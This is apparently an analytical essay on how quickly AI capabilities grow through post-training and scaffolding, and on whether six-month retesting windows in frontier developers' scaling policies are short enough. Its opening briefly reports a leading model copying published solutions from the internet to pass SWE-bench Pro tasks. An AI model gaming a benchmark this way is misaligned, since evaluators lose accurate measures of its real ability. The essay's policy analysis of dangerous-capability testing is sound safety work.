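The two results for Claude Opus 4.5 may differ because they came from different tasks and comparison scaffolds. Flaws in SWE-bench Pro may also explain the difference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. It also reported that one leading model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that the model still solved only 237 of those once the website was blocked. A scaffold with better web access can therefore raise a score without making the model a better programmer, though nobody has shown that this happened with Claude Opus 4.5. When Dan and colleagues compared scaffolds on open-weight models, the choice of scaffold affected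 cost more than accuracy.

Three other comparisons gave mixed results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens per solved task differed as much as 40-fold, but success rates were similar. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general research tasks and found large differences between scaffolds for some of them. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) compared four scaffolds on long tasks in several languages. The table gives the difference between the best and worst scaffold for each model.

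| Study | Model | Scaffolds | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace, harder tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 points, or 28 without runs affected by a software fault |
| Starace, harder tasks | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 6 points |
| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 8 points |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3 | 2 points |
| *PolyWorkBench* | Most affected of eight models | 4 | 22.5 points |
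| *PolyWorkBench* | GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.9 points |

The large differences are probably somewhat exaggerated. Subtracting the worst score from the best gives a positive number even when the scaffolds are equally good, because scores vary by chance. Starace's simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two. The small differences are uncertain too. The 8-point gap that Vats and Golev found could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 18 points, so a study of 50 tasks could easily miss an improvement large enough to matter for a safety buffer.

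Better models do not necessarily depend less on their scaffolds, although their scores can vary less from one scaffold to another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives scores on bug-fixing tasks of 23.2 to 38.8 percent for GPT-4o, depending on the scaffold, and 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. But the newer models also had fewer failures left to correct. The best scaffold eliminated about 20 percent of the failures that GPT-4o had with the worst one, and about 16 percent for the two Claude models, so the models differ much less by this measure. Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds, but found that Claude Opus 4.7 gained more on the harder tasks than Anthropic's smaller models did, once the faulty runs were excluded.

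A scaffold can also lower a model's score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion weights scored 66.6 percent when writing a missing piece of code directly. Inside a scaffold, where it had to find the relevant file itself, it scored 39.6 percent with ten steps and 63.5 percent with 75. A smaller version of the model did better with the scaffold than without it.

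Training a model for a particular scaffold complicates the comparison further. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning improved one model by 0.6 points in its developer's own scaffold and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model may already have been well adapted to its developer's scaffold, in which case much of the gain in Codex came from learning to use an unfamiliar one.

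Developers can respond by trying several scaffolds in the first assessment and keeping the best result. All the scaffolds in each comparison existed at the same time, so even a 28-point difference between them is no evidence of how fast techniques improve.

### How much arrives between tests

Measuring that rate requires testing old and new techniques on the same model. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to doing this for one scaffold in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source programming scaffold, with an unchanged model on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The success rate varied between 23 and 39 percent with no significant upward trend, while the number of tokens used nearly doubled. Releases with more new features tended to score higher, however.

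METR's 2024 experiment also gives a rough rate of improvement. The scaffolds it tested represented about a year of METR's development work, and the last scored 8 points higher than the first with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. If that gain is spread evenly over the year, it comes to 2 points every three months or 4 points every six, both well below what the experiment could reliably detect.

| Unchanged model or base | Change | Time between results | Could the first tester have used the technique? |
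|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with OpenAI's post-training | 5% to 30% | Not stated | Only after OpenAI had developed it |
| GPT-4, with METR's scaffolds | 30% to 38%, possibly chance | About a year of development | Partly |
| OLMoE, mostly unchanged pretraining | 35 to 48 | Not stated | Probably not |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, with cheap improvements | 58% to over 81% | None needed | Yes |
| A recent model, with 20 times the tokens | 40 minutes to 4 hours | None needed | Yes |
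| GPT-5.6 Sol, with two settings | 13.3% to 38.3% | None needed | Yes |
| One model, with 35 releases of Qwen Code | No significant change | 35 releases | No |

The gains that did not depend on time passing are large, while the two rough measurements of scaffold progress show small gains. This favours spending more on the first assessment over shortening the retesting window from six months to three. But both measurements follow a single team's software, whereas an attacker can choose the best published scaffold. Neither would have captured an advance like reasoning training, which changes the weights.

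The tasks are a further reason for caution, because most of these experiments used programming, puzzles or general research. METR warned that dangerous skills might have more room for improvement because OpenAI had not already optimised its models for them. AISI's hacking tasks and OpenAI's biology tests come closer to the abilities that safety policies cover. In those two experiments, neither organisation retested the same model three or six months later with the best methods then available, so neither measured how much of a safety buffer those months would use up.

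## Successive released models compared over three and six months

Comparing a developer's successive releases shows how much its models improved over a known number of months. It does not identify the cause, because a new release may differ from the last in pretraining, fine-tuning, scaffold and inference compute at the same time. Pairs of releases with the same base model come closest to isolating the effect of post-training.

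### Releases that appear to share a base model

Developers rarely reveal which base model a release uses, but the base model's loss on unseen text (lower is better) offers a clue. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and warned that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

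Kaplan's examples are models with almost equal losses but very different abilities. The scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post. They use AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number.

| Releases | Dates | Index score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first and second versions | June and October 2024 | 130 to 133 | Nearly equal |
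| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) and 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 and February 2025 | 133 to 140 | Nearly equal |
| GPT-4o and o1 | May and December 2024 | 127 to 142.5 | About 0.904 for both |
| o1 and o3 | December 2024 and April 2025 | 142.5 to 149 | About 0.904 and 0.902 |

Two models with a shared base would have equal losses, but so could models with separate bases of the same quality. The evidence that GPT-4o and o1 share a base is fairly strong, because Epoch AI had already picked GPT-4o as o1's likely predecessor on other grounds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

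The three Claude releases gained 10 points in eight months, or 3.75 points per three months and 7.5 per six. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in eleven months, or 6 per three months and 12 per six. Epoch AI puts the trend for the best models of any developer at 16.6 points a year. At that rate, OpenAI's gain would have taken about sixteen months, and OpenAI achieved it without a noticeably better base model.

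These rates are probably higher than usual, because Kaplan chose the examples to show gains that loss can fail to reflect, and both series span the introduction of reasoning training. The Claude series also gained more than twice as many points in its second four months as in its first four, so two windows of equal length would have covered very different amounts of progress.

Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are a more recent pair with a less certain base. Their developer, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released them five weeks apart. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) followed on 12 August with these scores:

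| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks | 56 | 61 |
| CursorBench v3.2 | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| APEX-Agents | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Terminal-Bench v3.0 | 15.7% | 26% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 54% | 65.9% |

APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, writes that Grok 4.6 kept its predecessor's base of 1.5 trillion weights and improved only through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. xAI instead describes a longer "supplemental training run" with new data and an improved training method, which it says gave the later stages a stronger foundation. xAI's page is the better source, and APIYI also dates the release five days too early. The two accounts are consistent if the supplemental run continued from the same original pretraining. The gain would then still count as a post-training enhancement in the broad sense, because everything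 that changed came after the initial large run. But it is weak evidence of what fine-tuning alone can do in five weeks.

Cursor, the programming tool that sells access to the models, lists a further rise for Grok 4.7, from 48.5 to 56.7 percent on a test of clinical reasoning. On a set of legal tasks, the three versions scored 12.9, 15.8 and 19.6 percent. Cursor offers Grok 4.7 at the same price and speed as 4.6. This is consistent with an unchanged model size but does not show that the two models share a base. Scores from different announcements can also be hard to compare. xAI's announcement lists a rating of 1,753 for Grok 4.6 on a test of office work, while Cursor's lists 1,605 on a similarly named test.

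A chart of Anthropic's models that METR published in November 2026 shows a much smaller difference. It includes unreleased models, two of which share dates with public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) infers that each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model, though a shared date is weak evidence of that. The two models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 index points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate.

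### Why GPT-5 could use less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 within six months, in August. GPT-5 is better at many useful tasks, but Epoch AI estimates that it took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training yielding more improvement per dollar than pretraining.

Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling the post-training compute for an extra $4 million was at least as useful as tripling the pretraining compute for an extra $400 million. If the developer instead uses the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training to save on pretraining, the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million.

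OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because experiments on larger models take more time and computation and OpenAI lacked enough suitable training data. Competition put OpenAI under pressure to release something soon, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Outsiders have to guess at these costs, but Kaplan's comparison supports the general point without relying on them. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base than o3, with a lower loss (about 0.876 against 0.902), but it scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. A developer that tracked only training compute or loss would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

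Epoch AI expected the advantage to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 10 percent after four months and 100 percent after eight. At that point, tripling it would double total compute, and developers would have good reason to improve pretraining again.

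OpenAI's published losses fit that expectation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz notes that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted the comparison. If this reading is right, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their three- and six-month clauses while most of OpenAI's progress was coming from post-training.

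### How far time horizons grow in one window

METR's time horizons give a longer record. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each of its software tasks, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

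If the horizon of the best models doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(w/d) in w months. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). METR also suggested that progress in 2024 might be faster, with a doubling every three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's enlarged set of tasks, models released in 2024 and 2025 doubled their horizons about every 3.5 months. The table also includes AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. The last column allows a month for testing and a decision.

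| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 1.35-fold | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI, hacking) | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 4 months (middle of METR's first estimate for 2024) | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 3.5 months (models of 2024 and 2025) | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 4-fold |

At the fastest rate, models improve as much in three months as they did in six at the slowest.

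Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at the ability to complete 16-hour hacking tasks. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, a developer that tests every six months should set its alarm level at 8.8 hours. If it doubles every 3.5 months, the alarm level should be 4.9 hours, or 8.8 hours if the developer tests every three months. This applies the window condition to task length, with the buffer equal to the threshold divided by the alarm level.

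Individual releases can depart far from the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, the example used in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites an estimate of about 12 hours for it. That is a 2.5-fold increase, while a 3.5-month doubling time would predict a 1.6-fold increase.

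The true increase may have been much smaller or larger. METR revised its set of tasks between the two measurements and corrected a statistical mistake shortly after the second. Even with the new tasks, the upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure. METR had measured how long humans took for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest.

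By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The 3.5-month figure therefore describes models up to the end of 2025, and models released since then may have improved faster or slower. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown once reinforcement learning made up a large share of training compute.

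### How much of the growth comes from post-training

A new release can include a better base model, which further work on an older model can't provide. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examines how much post-training can do by itself, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Outsiders can download the base models and measure their loss directly, which they can't do for Claude or GPT.

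Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equally good bases, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (35 to 75 percent) did not depend on a better base.

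| Trend | Points a year | In 3 months | In 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning models with equally good bases | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Best open models | 13.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Best models of any kind (Epoch AI) | 16.6 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic's recent models, on its own version of the index | 29 | 7.3 | 14.5 |

The rate in the first row is the closest measure of the gains that a calendar trigger has to catch. It is well below the rates for Claude Sonnet (about 15 points a year) and for OpenAI's series from GPT-4o to o3 (about 24). One likely reason is that every model in Ivanov's sample already had reasoning training, so the sample leaves out the large gain from introducing it. Ivanov says the result may not carry over to closed models. Developers of open models can also learn from the output of stronger closed ones.

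A rough conversion to training compute allows this rate to be compared with the safety buffer. Ho and Berg estimate that o1's gain over GPT-4o on science questions was equivalent to about 9 times more training compute, and o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. If 15.5 points always correspond to a factor of 9, and the two versions of the index are interchangeable, then 6.9 points a year correspond to about 2.7-fold, close to Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold. At either rate, with a factor of 1.5 left in the buffer, three months would be short enough and six would be slightly too long. If o1's gain was 100-fold, at the top of Epoch AI's range, the rate would be nearly 8-fold a year and even three months would be too long.

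Post-training may account for less of the progress in 2026 than it did before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The improvement in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would take about 15 months at the old rate and about two at the new one. A model that finished pretraining in January 2026 does not benefit from this acceleration. Differences between successive releases are therefore probably more likely than before to overstate how much an unchanged model can gain in a window.

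The sudden change may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, attributes it to two years of delayed pretraining research coming together in one model around March 2026, after OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining. Toby Ord, cited by Mowshowitz, suspects the change is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

General ability did not speed up at the same moment. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's changes trend when OpenAI's loss does. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, which loss doesn't capture. Post-training may also have contributed less just as pretraining contributed more, or loss on OpenAI's own code may be a poor guide to general ability. Nobody has yet established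 which of these explanations hold.

Progress also varies by type of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. Developers were using more reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same months, so Epoch AI could not tell which was responsible. Progress on the fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, was steady throughout. WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Hacking agents use tools and make many attempts, so their abilities may follow the faster pattern of the other three measures.

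### When research itself speeds up

A six-month window allows more progress when research goes faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives some idea of the possible change. The company estimates, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

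If Claude's 26 percent had taken no time and people had done the rest at their usual pace, research would have gone 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. A six-month window would then have covered about eight months of progress at the old pace. The real figure is lower because Claude's part takes some time, but this may be outweighed because people also use Claude in much of the work they lead themselves, which raises the figure, perhaps by a lot.

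Measurements of the models suggest a larger effect. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own work on research probably explains most of the acceleration.

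| Speed compared with 2024 to 2025 | Earlier progress covered by 3 months | By 6 months | Window equivalent to the old 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.9 months | 7.8 months | 4.6 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 18 months | 2 months |

On the central estimate, Anthropic would have needed to return to a three-month limit by late 2026 to cover as much progress as six months did when it wrote the six-month clause. This assumes that work on existing models speeds up as much as work on new ones, which METR's comparison doesn't show because it follows successive models. AI can also help testers build tasks and scaffolds faster, which would make a shorter limit easier to meet, though it would help less with a trial in a physical laboratory.

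Outsiders can't fully check METR's result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at the first Mythos model, with no other change of pace, could explain the results from the public models alone. The continued acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. dprkay added such a jump to the trend and still found that progress after it was 1.63 times as fast as before.

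A rival explanation is that Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist (2024) suggests in a comment on METR's report in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning, at least one company should have sped up twice, but each did so only once.

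Under either explanation, six months now covers about twice as much progress at Anthropic as it used to. If the cause is a late start with reasoning training, shortening the retesting window once would be enough, but if AI keeps accelerating research, any fixed window would eventually become too long again.

### Frequent releases and the models they leave behind

Developers can reply that they now release models too often for the window to matter much. If each new model gets a full test at launch, the newest one rarely reaches its retesting date. METR added GPT-5 to its log of measurements in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 in April. No gap was longer than about three and a half months, and the gaps between releases may be even shorter because METR skips some models. The Grok models came out more often than these.

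For the newest model, this is a good argument against worrying about the difference between three and six months. It assumes the developer tests each release thoroughly with current methods. A good result for the newest model also gives some reassurance about its predecessors, but only until the newest model crosses a threshold. A calendar trigger then matters mainly for models that people still use after the developer has moved on to a newer one.

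Customers may avoid the newest model because of its price. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, points to an August 2026 Financial Times report whose headline describes this pattern. Cheaper models are not always older, and the report does not include traffic figures for older versions. A developer can measure this traffic for the models it hosts. It could then retest only the old models with substantial use or weak safeguards and withdraw those that nobody needs.

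Open models remain available even if their developers stop supporting them, so anyone who kept a copy of the oldest models in Ivanov's sample, from January 2025, can apply 2026 methods to them. At 6.9 points a year with base quality held constant, a model would gain about 10 points over the sample's eighteen months, the same as the difference between the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This estimate reflects what companies achieved with their own data and computing power. An individual with a better scaffold would probably gain less, but a rival laboratory could gain that much or more.

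A developer can also publish a model's weights long after last testing it. According to Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*, in 2026 Elon Musk planned to publish the weights of an older, half-trillion-parameter Grok model later that year. Its replacement, three times the size, had already finished its initial training. The older model would still matter after customers got the stronger one, because publication would give outsiders their first chance to fine-tune it without restrictions, using every technique invented since its release. A full test just before publication would be more useful than one on a fixed date, because it would be the developer's last chance to see results and still keep the weights private.

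## What happened when developers worked to these limits

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both set three-month limits, but only Anthropic has published an account of how well it kept to its limit. That account covers the first year of its policy. Most of the evidence on the six-month clause that followed is in the documents Anthropic released with new models.

### A year of testing every three months

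By May 2024, Anthropic was retesting its most capable model every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning, according to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Anthropic did not mention retesting any other models. The policy had left open whether finished models needed new tests.

The most informative tests were also the slowest. Question sets were quick to run but could reflect real risks poorly. Trials that compared people using the model with people using a search engine needed careful baselines and enough participants. Engineers had to build realistic, secure simulated environments for automated tasks. Anthropic also used expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, but found this less rigorous and harder to repeat.

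Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude 3 Opus, published the same month, included a forecast for only one period, three more months of better elicitation without further pretraining. Anthropic's teams gave the model about a 30 percent chance of passing the warning level for autonomous action, about a 30 percent chance of passing at least one of those for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5 percent chance of passing the one for hacking. If these chances were independent, the model had a 53 percent chance of passing at least one warning level within three months. If the same improvements would have driven all three, the chance was about 30 percent. At the same odds per quarter, each 30 percent chance would become 51 percent over six months.

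Anthropic intended a sixfold buffer between the warning levels and the capability thresholds, so an alarm would not have meant that the model was already dangerous. When a reader asked how high such an estimate would have to be before the company acted, an Anthropic employee answered that carrying on was reasonable almost regardless of the figure, because the buffer covered this case. The employee expected the company to repeat the tests early if it found a technique likely to set off an alarm. This reasoning is sound if the buffer is sixfold, but five months later Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that.

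No later test properly checked the forecast. In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed Claude 3 Opus. According to the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the new model had not reached the fourfold rise in effective compute that required a full round of tests. Anthropic tested it anyway, partly because it still had much to learn about how often to test. The model stayed below every warning level, which suggests that the weaker Claude 3 Opus would have done so too. But Anthropic had designed new tests for this round, so nobody can compare the result directly with the forecast.

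Claude 3 Opus had come out in March, so its three-month retest was due around June. Anthropic did not mention the three-month rule in the June document or say whether the new round also counted as that retest.

### The October 2024 review

When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit, having used the extra time to improve elicitation.
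- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, which one reading of the policy required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N or prompting the model to reason step by step.
- In one area, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which would add only about 2 percent to effective compute even if post-training multiplied it tenfold a year.

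The missing techniques matter more than the late finish, because they affect every result in the tests concerned and an attacker could have used them on the day of release. The missing buffer design matters most for the choice of interval, because a developer that doesn't know the size of its buffer can't tell whether three months is short enough, even if it finishes every round on time. The late finish was therefore the least important shortfall for safety, although it was the one outsiders could most easily have checked.

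### Was lack of time the problem?

Anthropic extended the window from three months to six to avoid rushed tests. According to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month schedule forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive tests and better methods.

The review partly supports this, since the late round overran because testers wanted more time for elicitation. But adding best-of-N or step-by-step prompting doesn't take three months. Both techniques were already well known and mainly require inference compute. Anthropic responded to these omissions by tracking them systematically, which would help at any interval. Lack of time better explains the difficulty with human trials and new simulated environments.

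Anthropic could have repeated automated tests every three months and the slower human trials every six, rather than doubling the whole window. It did not discuss this option in the change log, although its testing in August 2025 came close to it.

Anthropic also carried out two demanding rounds of testing about three months apart in 2025, when it had new models to release. It ran trials with human participants for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, and for Claude Opus 4, released in May. This suggests that the difficulty was partly staffing and preparation, which a company can address without changing the deadline. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have done the same in 2024, because the second round could build on methods introduced in the first.

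In the same rewrite, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for the buffer because it considered the science of evaluations too immature for a confident number. This was more honest than keeping a figure it could not support. But uncertainty about the buffer is normally a reason to test more often, and Anthropic doubled the testing interval to six months. Without the figure, outsiders also could not calculate whether six months was short enough.

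### Objections and a reply from inside Anthropic

In online discussion of the new policy that October, one critic objected to the word "routinely" in Anthropic's promise to check routinely whether six months had passed and, if so, to run a comprehensive assessment. The critic wanted Anthropic to promise an assessment at least every six months, since the check itself might come late. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already amounted to this.

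Another participant pointed out that the old rule seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round within three months of finishing the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. The new clause instead set the date for starting a round, and the policy allowed about a month to finish it. The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended to wait no more than six months, and complained mainly that the loose wording made companies' commitments hard to compare. Judging by the three-day delay, the change was sensible, but a company that wants others to check its compliance should also specify how often it checks whether a new round is due.

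The critic considered six months acceptable for now, but expected it to become too long once models approached dangerous levels or progress accelerated. The critic would then want the final version tested before each release, rather than an assurance that a model had been outside the buffer at some point in the past six months. The critic acknowledged that such tests are expensive, delay releases and give companies a reason to rush. Pre-release tests would not detect capabilities that a new scaffold adds to a model already on the market, so they could supplement a calendar trigger but not replace it.

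The sharpest disagreement was about elicitation. Anthropic wrote in its review that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but in its earlier report on Claude 3 Opus it had expected that its tests substantially underestimated the model, and that better fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds could considerably improve the model's performance. An employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own evaluations, then acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" but wrote that the model was far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it past them.

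This version is more credible, although Anthropic had estimated the distance using the same weak tests. Later results are consistent with it. Anthropic tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month with stronger elicitation methods, and the model did not need level 3 safeguards either.

SaferAI criticised the rewrite for replacing numbers with descriptions. Version 1.0 had set a 50 percent success rate on autonomy tasks as one sign of a level 3 model. Version 2.0 instead described abilities, such as doing all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. SaferAI argued that this let the company change its criteria to suit itself as models improved and asked the public to trust its judgement. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology matured.

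The old number was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic had called the listed tasks placeholders and expected to change them. Anthropic defended the new approach by saying that fixed tests can miss new risks and that its most accurate tests change often. But testers need the same tasks in each round to measure how much a model gained during the window.

### Decisions under the six-month clause

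A week after the clause took effect, Anthropic announced the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the model did not trigger the full evaluation protocol. The company still tested its weapons-related, hacking and autonomous abilities, and found it stronger in all three areas. The UK and US AI safety institutes also tested it before release, and METR assessed it separately.

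On Anthropic's internal programming test, the success rate rose from 64 percent for the June version to 78 percent for the upgrade. Both versions' training data ends in April 2024, which is consistent with a shared base model. If they share one, this was the type of gain the calendar trigger was meant to catch, and it arrived in four months without setting off the compute trigger. Anthropic found the gain because it chose to test the new release.

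Anthropic's round of testing for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was much fuller than the 2024 tests, which had lacked basic techniques. According to its *System Card* (2025), the company tested several versions from different points in training, including some that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It compiled all their scores in a final report, and based its decision on the release candidates' abilities and the trends it had seen during training. It also used human trials and expert red-teaming, and a second internal team criticised the findings.

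Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it applied level 3 safeguards as a precaution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, remained under level 2, and the Opus 4 result could no longer be used to show that this was enough. But Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 4, which was generally more capable than 3.7 Sonnet, and found that it did not need level 3 safeguards. That was a good reason to leave 3.7 Sonnet at level 2 in May, but the tests did not cover techniques invented later.

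The clearest application of the clause came on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that the model met neither criterion for a new comprehensive assessment. Its effective compute was less than four times that of Opus 4, and six months' worth of improvements had not accumulated, since only about two and a half months had passed. The whole testing process was therefore optional, as thezvi observed in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*.

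Anthropic ran automated tests anyway. It left out human trials and expert red-teaming, skipped tests on which models already scored too high to show further progress, and did not ask government partners for new tests before release. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Difficult software tasks solved on average, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
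| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| First virology design task | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Second virology design task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 2.99-fold | 2.84-fold |
| Reinforcement learning in a text-based task | 0.625 | 0.425 |

Anthropic counted a hacking exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. The small and mixed changes support its description of the model as an incremental improvement. However, Anthropic did not publish its estimate of effective compute or explain how it would derive one from these scores, so readers can't check how far the model was from the fourfold trigger. One customer, the programming platform Windsurf, reported a larger improvement of one standard deviation on its own test.

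A model that is not "notably more capable" may still need watching, because small gains can quickly close the gap to a warning level. Anthropic had set a warning level of 50 percent, or 21 tasks, for the difficult software tasks. Opus 4 was 4.4 tasks short of it, and Opus 4.1 solved 1.8 more, closing about two-fifths of the gap. At that pace, the models would close the whole gap in about six months. This estimate is rough because it rests on one small difference between two averages. The warning level also belonged to a checkpoint that called for further testing, not to a capability threshold.

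### Was any test due to the calendar alone?

There is no clear public example. The evaluation rounds Anthropic published in 2025 and early 2026 accompanied new models, and the company generally said its policy required them, without singling out the six-month date. The system card abstracts for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) both describe the evaluations as mandated by the policy, but neither identifies the trigger. The first refers only to a set of evaluations, and the second to evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

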